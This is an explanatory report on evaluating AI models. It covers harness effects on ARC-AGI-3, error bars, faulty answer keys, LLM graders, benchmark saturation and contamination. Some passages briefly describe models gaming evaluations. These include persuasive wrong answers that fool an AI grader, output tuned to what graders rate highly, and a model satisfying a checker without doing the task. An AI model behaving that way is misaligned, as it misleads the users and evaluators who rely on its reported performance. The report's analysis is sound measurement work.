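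The closed division's like-for-like rules also remove the most common source of unfair comparisons. Because MLPerf has no official overall score, a company cannot use a strong result on one test to hide a weak one on another. For example, NVIDIA's gain of 1.4 on the recommendation test appears in the same table as its gain of 2 on DeepSeek-V3.

MLCommons cannot force companies to enter, and a price in its tables would soon be out of date. Buyers can fill some of the gaps by using the tables to choose a few candidates, renting each for a day and running their own work on it. MLCommons's Endpoints software is open source, so buyers can measure the candidates with the same tool the submitters used.

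## Scoring what a language model can do

In MLPerf's closed division every submitter runs the same model, so a better score is evidence about the machine. Capability tests are meant to compare models, so testers have to hold the rest of the set-up constant, or at least report it. Much of that set-up is in the harness, the software around the model that controls what tools it can use and what it remembers between steps. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a case from September 2026, when testers published two scores for one model on the same day, 99.9% and 62.7%. With the model at its maximum effort setting both times, the scores were 98.6% and 62.7%, so almost all of the gap came from the harness.

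### What two scores must have in common

A model's score can change if the prompt includes worked examples, explains how to format the answer, or tells the model to check its work.

Giving a model tools changes what a benchmark measures. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could run its own code on a set of puzzle games, it wrote route finders, planners and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* counts the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The people who set the human baseline played without such tools.

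The number of attempts can matter even more. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five tries 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If one laboratory allows a single try and another counts any success in five, they would publish scores of 30% and 83% for the same model.

The budget limits how many tokens, minutes or dollars a model may use. In one of ARC Prize's set-ups, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at its low effort setting and 62.7% at its maximum. More effort did not always help, since the model scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, twice its low-effort result.

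The scoring code determines whether "0.5" is correct when the answer key has "1/2", and how unfinished tasks count. If a model finishes 80 of 100 tasks and gets 60 right, it scores 60% if unfinished tasks count as incorrect and 75% if they are excluded. ARC Prize counts them as incorrect, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is the set of puzzle games that GPT-6 Astra was playing. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, and the best models solved it within months. In each game, the model sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted moves, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing.

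The score depends on how many moves the model needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of moves among those who completed it. A model gets 100% if it completes every level in no more moves than the baseline. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, presumably in part because each level's baseline excludes people who gave up on it.

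ARC Prize tests models in two set-ups. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer built for its own customers. These also preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the conversation when it gets long.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat Astra on the standard set-up with 81.2%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had put Fable at 79% in November. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score per model, 97.72% for Fable, and does not name the set-up. Its OpenAI and Google figures match the adapter results, so Fable's figure is probably an adapter result too.

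| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Astra leads in one column and Fable in the other. Google's model almost ties with Fable in the right-hand column but trails it by about 30 points in the middle column.

OpenAI had explained the likely cause in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored only 7.8%. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public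 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize's September tests of GPT-6 Astra fit this explanation. With the adapter, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting, so extra reasoning made little difference once the model had access to its earlier reasoning. On games it solved both with and without the adapter, it used 49% fewer tokens with it. The adapter set-up scored higher than the standard one and cost less, at about $19,000 for its best run compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

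OpenAI's July result also led to an unfair comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* set Sol's 38.3% against 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But Sol's score came from the public games, while ARC Prize had tested Opus 5 on games it keeps hidden, so the scores don't show which model was better. The public games seem easier, since Sol had scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the hidden ones with the standard software.

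### A common set-up or each model's best

ARC Prize favors a common set-up because it treats every company alike and exposes weaknesses that clever software would hide. The foundation also believes that a truly general AI should solve these games using only its own notes. MLPerf's closed division has a similar purpose, since it stops a company from winning with changes that its rivals could not make.

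An identical set-up can still handicap some models more than others. Without the adapter, Gemini 4 Argon scored 48 points lower, Astra 30 points lower and Fable 16 to 19 points lower. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, and its products work that way, so few customers would use the models under the conditions of the standard test. The ranking on the standard set-up partly measures how well each model performs without its usual memory.

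If every developer chooses its own set-up, someone may build the solution into the software. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% in the official software. The harness is impressive engineering, but much of the credit for the score belongs to its designers rather than the model.

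Their method also reran any game that scored below 80, with a stronger model or a higher effort setting, and kept the better result. Keeping the better of two results raises a score even if nothing has improved. If a model is equally likely to score 40 or 80 on a game, its average is 60, but the better of two runs averages 70.

In his reply to OpenAI, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings if they were not developed for the test and every customer could use them. He accepted that companies would then use different settings, as long as they reported the settings and the cost.

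That rule seems right for anyone choosing a model to use, because it tests what a customer can get. The standard score measures something narrower, but it is still useful to researchers who want to know what a model can do with very little help. Since September, ARC Prize has published both scores, with labels. A headline that quotes only one of them will mislead some readers.

### Sampling error

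Even with a fixed set-up, chance affects a score. The test contains only some of the questions its designers could have asked, and a different selection would have produced a slightly different score. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool.

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one such sample to another. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, it has the same form as the formula MLPerf uses for response times:

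standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or 1.79 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the model's score on the whole pool of questions is probably between 76.5% and 83.5%. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions.

Now suppose a second model scores 83% on a test of the same length. If each model had answered its own random selection of 500 questions, the margin on the gap between them would be 4.8 points, and a three-point lead could easily be luck. But models normally answer the same questions, and they tend to find the same ones hard. Miller found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question-by-question scores of leading models. A paired comparison uses this by looking only at the questions on which the models differ:

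| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 380 | 20 |
| First model wrong | 35 | 65 |

Of the 500 questions, the second model got 35 right that the first got wrong, and got 20 wrong that the first got right, so it leads by 15 questions, or three points. The 445 questions on which the models agree favour neither. The standard error of the gap is √((55 ÷ 500 − 0.03²) ÷ 500), or 1.48 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of 2.9 points. A lead of 3 ± 2.9 points is just large enough to count as a real difference by the usual standard. Anyone can do this calculation if the tester publishes the result for each question, but the two totals alone are not enough.

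Some tests have a margin much larger than the simple formula suggests, because their questions come in groups. A reading test might have 100 passages with five questions on each. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably miss several of its questions, so 500 questions contain less information than they appear to. Miller's correction works as follows:

1. Subtract the average score from the score on each question. With an average of 0.8, a correct answer gives 0.2 and a wrong one −0.8.
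2. Add up these differences within each passage.
3. Square the passage totals, add them together and take the square root.
4. Divide by the number of questions.

In the extreme case, the model gets all five questions right on 80 passages and all five wrong on the other 20. The passage totals are 1 and −4, their squares add up to 400, and the standard error is √400 ÷ 500, or four points. The margin rises from 3.5 points to 7.8, the same as for a test with only 100 questions. Miller found that on some popular tests, grouping made the true standard error more than three times as large as the simple one. ARC-AGI-3 has the same structure, since the levels of a game share their rules, and its public set has only 25 games.

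Chance also affects a model's score because most models can answer the same question differently each time. Testers can reduce this effect by asking every question several times and averaging the results. If a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, asking each one four times would shrink the margin of error by 29%. Even an unlimited number of repeats would shrink it by only 42%, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

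Few published comparisons include margins of error. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports on one that does, a 55-task leaderboard for building interactive 3D scenes that uses Elo ratings, a system from chess. Fable 5.2 had 1,271 points, with a 95% interval from 1,246 to 1,297. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 1,204, with an interval from 1,176 to 1,232, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 1,202. Fable's 67-point lead over Sonnet means winning about 60% of head-to-head comparisons, and the lead is clear because their intervals don't overlap. Sonnet's two-point lead over Opus is too small to help a buyer choose between them.

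### Wrong answer keys and unreliable graders

A larger test reduces sampling error but does not correct for errors in the answer key. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 95%. A score of 97% would be a bad sign, because the model must have given some of the key's wrong answers, perhaps after seeing them in its training data.

The review of invalid questions that Stanford HAI cites suggests that mistakes on this scale are common, and leading models' scores often differ by only a point or two. Reviewers can look for mistakes efficiently by starting with questions where several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the answer key.

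Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark by program. Essays, reports and advice are not, so many benchmarks use another language model as the grader. Two error rates determine how far this distorts the result: the share of good answers that the grader accepts, *a*, and the share of bad answers that it accepts by mistake, *b*. If the true score is *p*, then:

reported score = *a* × *p* + *b* × (1 − *p*)

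If a grader accepts 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, a model with a true score of 80% gets 78%, and one with a true score of 50% gets 52.5%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 25.5, but the ranking stays the same.

A grader can rank two models in the wrong order if one model's bad answers fool it more often than the other's. Suppose the grader accepts 95% of good answers from both models. The first model gives good answers 70% of the time, and the grader accepts 10% of its bad ones. The second gives good answers 68% of the time but writes so persuasively that the grader accepts 30% of its bad ones. The reported scores are 69.5% and 74.2%, so the worse model scores almost five points higher.

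In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. AI graders can also be swayed by the order in which they see answers. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to compare, then swapped their order. It gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. Even so, it agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another, at least when neither side called a tie.

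Current graders are much better than GPT-4 was, but so are the models whose answers they mark. Testers can guard against grading errors by having people mark a random sample of each model's answers. They can then estimate *a* and *b* for each model and solve the equation for *p*. Showing the grader every pair of answers in both orders removes most of the effect of position.

### Does the test measure the ability?

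A score can be precise and correctly marked and still lack validity. For example, a law firm that wants to test whether a model can review contracts has to do four things to establish that the test is valid.

Scoring what a language model can do starts with defining the ability. "Legal reasoning" is too vague to test, but "finding clauses that expose our client to unlimited costs" is specific enough for two lawyers to agree on whether the model has done it.

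Then it chooses tasks that represent the work. Contracts from the firm's own files, in the same mix the firm receives, would be much better than questions from a law exam. Exam questions are easier to get, but they usually leave out the irrelevant pages and contradictory drafts that make the real job hard.

Next, the firm rules out shortcuts. If the dangerous clauses in the test are always the longest, a model can find them by length without understanding them. The firm can add long harmless clauses and see whether the score falls. On a multiple-choice test, it can delete the questions and leave only the answers. If there are four options and the model still scores far above 25%, the score expected from guessing, it is using clues unrelated to the question.

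Last, the firm compares scores with real outcomes. If higher-scoring models do not catch more of the problems in later contracts, the test is not measuring what the firm cares about, even if its questions look sensible.

Many published benchmarks skip some of these steps. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. The reviewers recorded how each paper defined the ability, chose tasks, scored answers and justified its claims. About half of the benchmarks aimed to measure something with a vague or disputed definition, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness". About 27% used convenience samples, meaning questions that were easy to obtain. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

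Bean and colleagues gave an example of how convenient questions can mislead. Mathematics exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to work with. A model could do very well on these exams and still make mistakes with larger numbers, so its score would not support a claim about arithmetic in general.

The review covers papers from academic conferences, and some of the benchmarks companies use most come from elsewhere. It also assesses benchmarks by what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be better than its documentation. Still, a reader of a typical paper in the sample could not tell whether one model's lead over another was real.

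ARC-AGI-3 does well on the early steps. Its designers specify the abilities they want to measure (exploring, building a model of the game, setting goals and planning), and unfamiliar games without instructions are hard to solve from memory. It is weaker on the step from the games to the real world. The games' rules never change and their goals are fixed, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they do not represent the complexity of real life. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* used the 99.9% score to help introduce "a new generation of intelligence". ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress, but said that a perfect score would not prove artificial general intelligence.

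### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

In programming, a benchmark score can be far from the outcome it is supposed to predict. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known coding benchmark, gives a model a real software project and a description of a fault. The model changes the code, and a program then runs the project's tests. If they pass, the task counts as solved.

The people who maintain a project also want code that other programmers can understand and that doesn't cause problems elsewhere in the project. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluator METR asked four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written changes and say whether they would merge each one, meaning add it to the project.

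Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the automatic tests. On average, the approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the fault properly or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written.

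The models had one attempt and could not respond to criticism, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after a review. The models also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the gap may be different for current ones. Even so, a manager who took a score of 60% to mean that the model could do 60% of the project's repairs without help would have been badly wrong.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. A maintainer's approval is a better target than passing tests, but it is harder to grade, and some of the disagreement that METR found among human decisions will remain in any benchmark designed to predict them. FrontierCode's validity depends on how often its grades match maintainers'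 decisions on the same code.

### What a composite index hides

A composite index combines several benchmarks into one number. Readers like them because no single test covers everything a model can do, and averaging also reduces the effect of a flaw in any one test. The price is that somebody has to choose the weights. Suppose two models take three tests:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
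| Coding | 80 | 60 |
| Science questions | 90 | 92 |
| Long documents | 50 | 65 |
| Average with equal weights | 73.3 | 72.3 |
| Average with half the weight on long documents | 67.5 | 70.5 |

The first model wins with equal weights, but the second wins if long documents count for half and the other two tests for a quarter each. Neither set of weights is wrong, which is one reason MLPerf publishes no overall score.

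A test's published weight does not fully show how much the test affects the ranking. A test on which the leading models all score between 94% and 96% will hardly affect their order even if its weight is large, while one on which they range from 20% to 80% can decide the order even if its weight is small.

Real indexes disagree in this way. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine sets of tests, ranked Fable 5.2 first in November 2026. Mowshowitz notes that Astra matched Fable on an index from Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath, and was well ahead of it on SemiAnalysis' GDPx. Fable also scored below Anthropic's own cheaper model, Opus 5.5, on two tests in which a judge assesses a finished piece of work.

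Fable's first place also depended on its effort setting. It scored 65 at maximum effort, but one setting lower it tied with its main rivals at 62. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the winning run averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and that the model produced almost four times as many tokens as the median competitor. It typically took more than four minutes to begin its answer. A customer service department could not use this configuration, but a law firm with documents to analyse overnight might be happy to pay for it.

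## Recognising a saturated benchmark and replacing it

Companies often keep quoting scores from a saturated benchmark long after the ranking of the top models has stopped meaning much. A benchmark is probably saturated if the leading models' scores are within each other's margins of error, or if they are close to the highest score possible given the errors in the benchmark.

Suppose two models score 97% and 98% on the same 500 questions, so the second got five more right. If the second solved ten questions that the first missed, and missed five that the first solved, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time by chance. Even if the second solved everything the first did plus five more, the figure would be about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

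Mistakes in the answer key can also explain the whole gap. If 3% of the key's answers are wrong, the model that scored 98% must have given at least five of those wrong answers, so the model with the lower score may be the better one.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated only when the top models are tied and near the ceiling. If the models tie well below it, they call the test stagnated, because later models may again get different scores. It is hard to tell saturation from stagnation using the scores alone. When every leading model is stuck at 80%, the remaining questions may be too difficult or they may be faulty, and somebody has to read them to find out.

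### A study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation on 60 text-based tests, taken mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. For each test they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap. Calling the result *R*, they defined a saturation index:

index = *e*^(−*R*²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five models' scores are bunched together and close to 0 when they are well separated. The study counted 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 tests reached that level.

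That count depends on how the index treats test size. It uses the square root of the number of questions to stop a few enormous tests from dominating, so a test with 500 questions counts as if it had about 22. If the best model scores 98% on that test and the fifth scores 97%, the index is 0.96, which is very high. With the full 500 questions it would be 0.36, which is only moderate. Across the sample, only 18% of the tests fall in the same category under both versions, although the order of the tests changes little. The index is therefore more useful for ranking tests by saturation than for deciding whether to retire a particular one.

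High saturation was somewhat more common among older tests, at 55% of those more than five years old and 43% of those less than two years old, but the trend was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index itself falls as the number of questions rises. Open-ended tests were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones.

The paper also concludes that keeping questions private does not prevent saturation, but the evidence is thin because only four of the 60 tests were private. Tests written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than others of a similar age.

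### Two tests that wore out within months

FrontierMath Tier 4, the research-level part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, took 14 months to saturate. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games, rose from almost zero to about 80% in eight months. The ARC-AGI-3 scores below come from the standard set-up.

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Best at launch | About 5% |
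| | Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| | Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best at launch | Under 1% |
| | About June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% |

The FrontierMath scores do not all come from the same test. In November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens per problem because the models kept running out. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all tiers. Epoch's earlier cautious estimate was 10%. In June Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

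If a third of the Tier 4 problems had been unanswerable, a perfect model would have scored about 67% on the old version, and observers might have concluded that it had reached the limit of its ability. Some of the rise from 38% to 97.6% must be due to the corrections. To find out how much, Epoch would have to compare one model's scores on both versions.

The new version probably has 41 private problems, so a score of 97.6% would mean 40 correct answers. Each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points, so the test cannot separate models with near-perfect scores. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, reports that AI has solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and that Epoch considers the tier saturated.

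ARC-AGI-3 is saturated when models use their developers' adapters, but in the standard set-up the games still separate the leading models.

### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024, OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, from an older benchmark. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress.

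OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

In 49 tasks, the tests required details that the description left out. For example, the tests for a repair to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, required a function called "get_annotation". The description did not give that name, so a correct repair that used a different one would fail. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for work beyond what the description covered. One description covered a single fault in SymPy, a mathematics package, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous problems.

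The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500. A model that fixed every bug correctly but could not guess the hidden requirements would therefore score about 84%. The best score was already within three points of that.

Some models could meet the tests' requirements without guessing. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning gave from memory the version of the software that had introduced it.

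OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about the tasks, and all three had memorised some of them. GPT-5.2 reproduced a repair when given a short piece of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task and its repair from the task's ID alone. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model had memorised, so nobody can correct their scores for this.

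The two problems made each other worse. As scores approached 84%, most of the unsolved tasks had unfair tests, and a model that had seen the answers was most likely to pass them. OpenAI concluded that further gains would mostly reflect exposure to the benchmark during training, so it stopped reporting the score and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI competes with the other companies whose models it examined, but anyone can check its examples against the public code.

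OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A new audit also estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

The engineers in that audit marked 34.1% of the tasks as broken. In 9.4% of the tasks, the main fault was a test that let incomplete repairs pass. About 25% had other faults that should lower scores, which implies a ceiling of roughly 75%. A model that scored 80.3% was probably meeting some hidden requirements by luck, good guesses or memory.

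### Saturation and mastery

If a test is valid and its questions are sound, scores near the ceiling mean that models can do the task it tests. But that task is usually narrower than the ability named in the test's title.

FrontierMath marks only the final answer, a number or formula produced by a short program that the model submits, and not the reasoning behind it. First Proof (2026), a series of tests in research mathematics, asks for complete proofs, which expert reviewers mark for correctness, clarity and credit to earlier work. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of First Proof's ten problems in October 2026, a month after it had saturated FrontierMath's Tier 4. The reviewers found adequate citations in only four of its ten solutions. A mathematician who wanted a publishable theorem would have learned little about these weaknesses from the Tier 4 score.

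### Writing harder questions

The obvious replacement for a saturated test is a harder one. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This removes the risk of a wrong answer key, although somebody still has to translate each conjecture into Lean correctly.

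GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two problems, and four other systems scored zero. The test cannot rank those four, just as it could not if they had all scored 100%. The low scores are also partly due to the budget of $300 per problem. AI systems had already solved famous problems elsewhere, and one of them disproved the unit distance conjecture in May. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that such announcements leave out the failed attempts and often the cost, so readers cannot work out a success rate from them.

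Testing one model on all 68 problems costs up to $20,400. Difficult questions are also expensive to write and check, so these tests tend to be small and have large margins of error. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems in the old Tier 4 that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI could not. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* treats even that 30-point gap as possibly due to chance.

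### Putting old and new tests on one scale

A new test also breaks the historical record, because 40% on a hard test may be better than 90% on an easy one. Exam boards have the same problem when they change their papers, and many of them use item response theory. This method estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people or models answering them at the same time. A common version is:

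*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *P* is the chance of a correct answer, *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, *P* is 50%.

Suppose *a* is 1, every question on an old test has a difficulty of 0, and every question on its replacement has a difficulty of 3. A model with an ability of 2 would score 88% on the old test and 27% on the new one, and the gap between those scores shows how much harder the new test is. A newer model that takes only the replacement and scores 73% must have an ability of 4. Its expected score on the old test is 98%, so the two models can go on the same chart.

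The formula also shows why a saturated test measures ability poorly. In this example, a question that a model has a 98% chance of answering correctly gives about one-fourteenth as much information about the model's ability as one with a 50% chance.

Linking two tests requires some models to take both, which is difficult when companies withdraw old models. It also fails if models have memorised the old questions, because those questions then look easier than they are. Linking further assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a formula of this kind to combine many benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but on software tests alone Fable led by 167 to 164.

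### Measuring difficulty in working hours

Points on a scale like Epoch's have no everyday meaning. The evaluator METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve like the one above, with the logarithm of human working time as the measure of difficulty.

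A five-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the model itself may finish in minutes or fail at once. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that the human times are probably too long, because the people who take the tests know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day.

Time horizons have no upper limit, but the tasks used to measure them can still become too easy. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. By February, METR considered even the larger set nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model usually failed only a few of the tasks, so METR could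 say little about where its limit was.

By November, METR had added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The main drawback of this method is the human labour it requires. If three experts each attempted 30 tasks that take 40 hours, they would need 3,600 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in January and used estimates for the rest.

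Results also depend on which tasks METR chooses. The January update raised the estimated time horizon of GPT-5 by 55% and lowered that of one GPT-4 version by 57%, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed.

### Replacing tests on a schedule

First Proof's organisers plan for saturation by using new problems in every round. The third round was in October 2026, and the next is due in January 2027. No model can have trained on the exact problems if the organisers keep them secret until the test.

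This takes a lot of expert time too. Thirty reviewers met for two days in October to grade the work of five systems, or about 60 person-days for at most 50 solutions. The rounds are also hard to compare. The best system solved nine of the ten problems, up from seven in the previous round, but the increase could easily be due to luck or an easier set of problems.

Organisers who keep a fixed test can decide in advance when to retire it, as Akhtar and colleagues recommend. For example, they could stop ranking the leading models once the top five have been statistically tied for two updates in a row. Without such a rule, companies may defend or abandon a test depending on how well they do on it. A retired test can still be useful for smaller models, such as those that run on phones, if their scores remain well below the ceiling.

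### How speed tests age

Speed tests do not saturate in the same way, because there is no perfect training time. If a system finishes in 24 seconds, a better one can finish in 12. An MLPerf test becomes outdated when companies stop using its model, or when runs become so short that the result is a poor guide to ordinary training.

MLPerf deals with saturation by raising accuracy targets and replacing models. When it raised the ResNet-50 target, systems had to train for longer, so a slower result in the next round did not necessarily mean a slower machine. Replacing BERT with Llama 3.1 8B ended the continuous record of results, because times on the two models cannot be compared directly.

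Running the same machine on both tests would give only a rough conversion between them, because one chip's advantage over another depends on the model, as NVIDIA's November results showed. An engineer who wants to know how much training hardware has improved since 2018 therefore has to combine the gains from several tests, each covering only a few years.

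## Preventing contamination and gaming

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. If a government judges schools by exam results, some schools will drill their pupils on past papers, and results will rise faster than knowledge. A high place on an AI leaderboard attracts customers and investors, so developers have similar reasons to care more about the score than about the ability it is meant to measure.

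A score can overstate a system's ability in four main ways:

- The developer trains the model on the test's questions or answers, perhaps by accident.
- The developer tunes the system to peculiarities of the test.
- The developer tries many versions and publishes only the best score.
- The model satisfies the checker, the program or judge that marks its work, without doing the task.

### Training on the test

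Developers collect training text from the web in bulk, and test questions come with it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets, so a developer who excludes the original may still train on a copy. Even a test with restricted access can leak, for example when one model is trained on the outputs of another that was exposed to it. Some designers add a canary string to the test, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test and remove it. This works only if developers search for the string and the copies still contain it.

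A small amount of contamination can matter. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) tested this by adding copies of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, to the training data of small models. With one copy, a model could do better than the researchers estimated was possible with clean data and unlimited computing power. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect. The largest model tested had 344 million weights, about 1/2,000 as many as DeepSeek-V3, so the effect on leading models may be quite different.

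The most direct check for contamination is to write new questions that match the old ones and compare models' scores on the two sets. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this with GSM1k, a set of new problems written to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K's school mathematics. Some model families did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

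Suppose a model scores 90% on the old questions and 80% on the new ones. The new questions may be harder. To check, testers need a second model that cannot have seen the old questions, such as one trained before they were published. If that model drops from 60% to 57%, difficulty explains roughly three points of the first model's drop and leaves seven unexplained. With 1,000 questions in each set, the margin of error on those seven points is about five points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the gap could still come from practice on thousands of similar questions rather than memory of the old ones.

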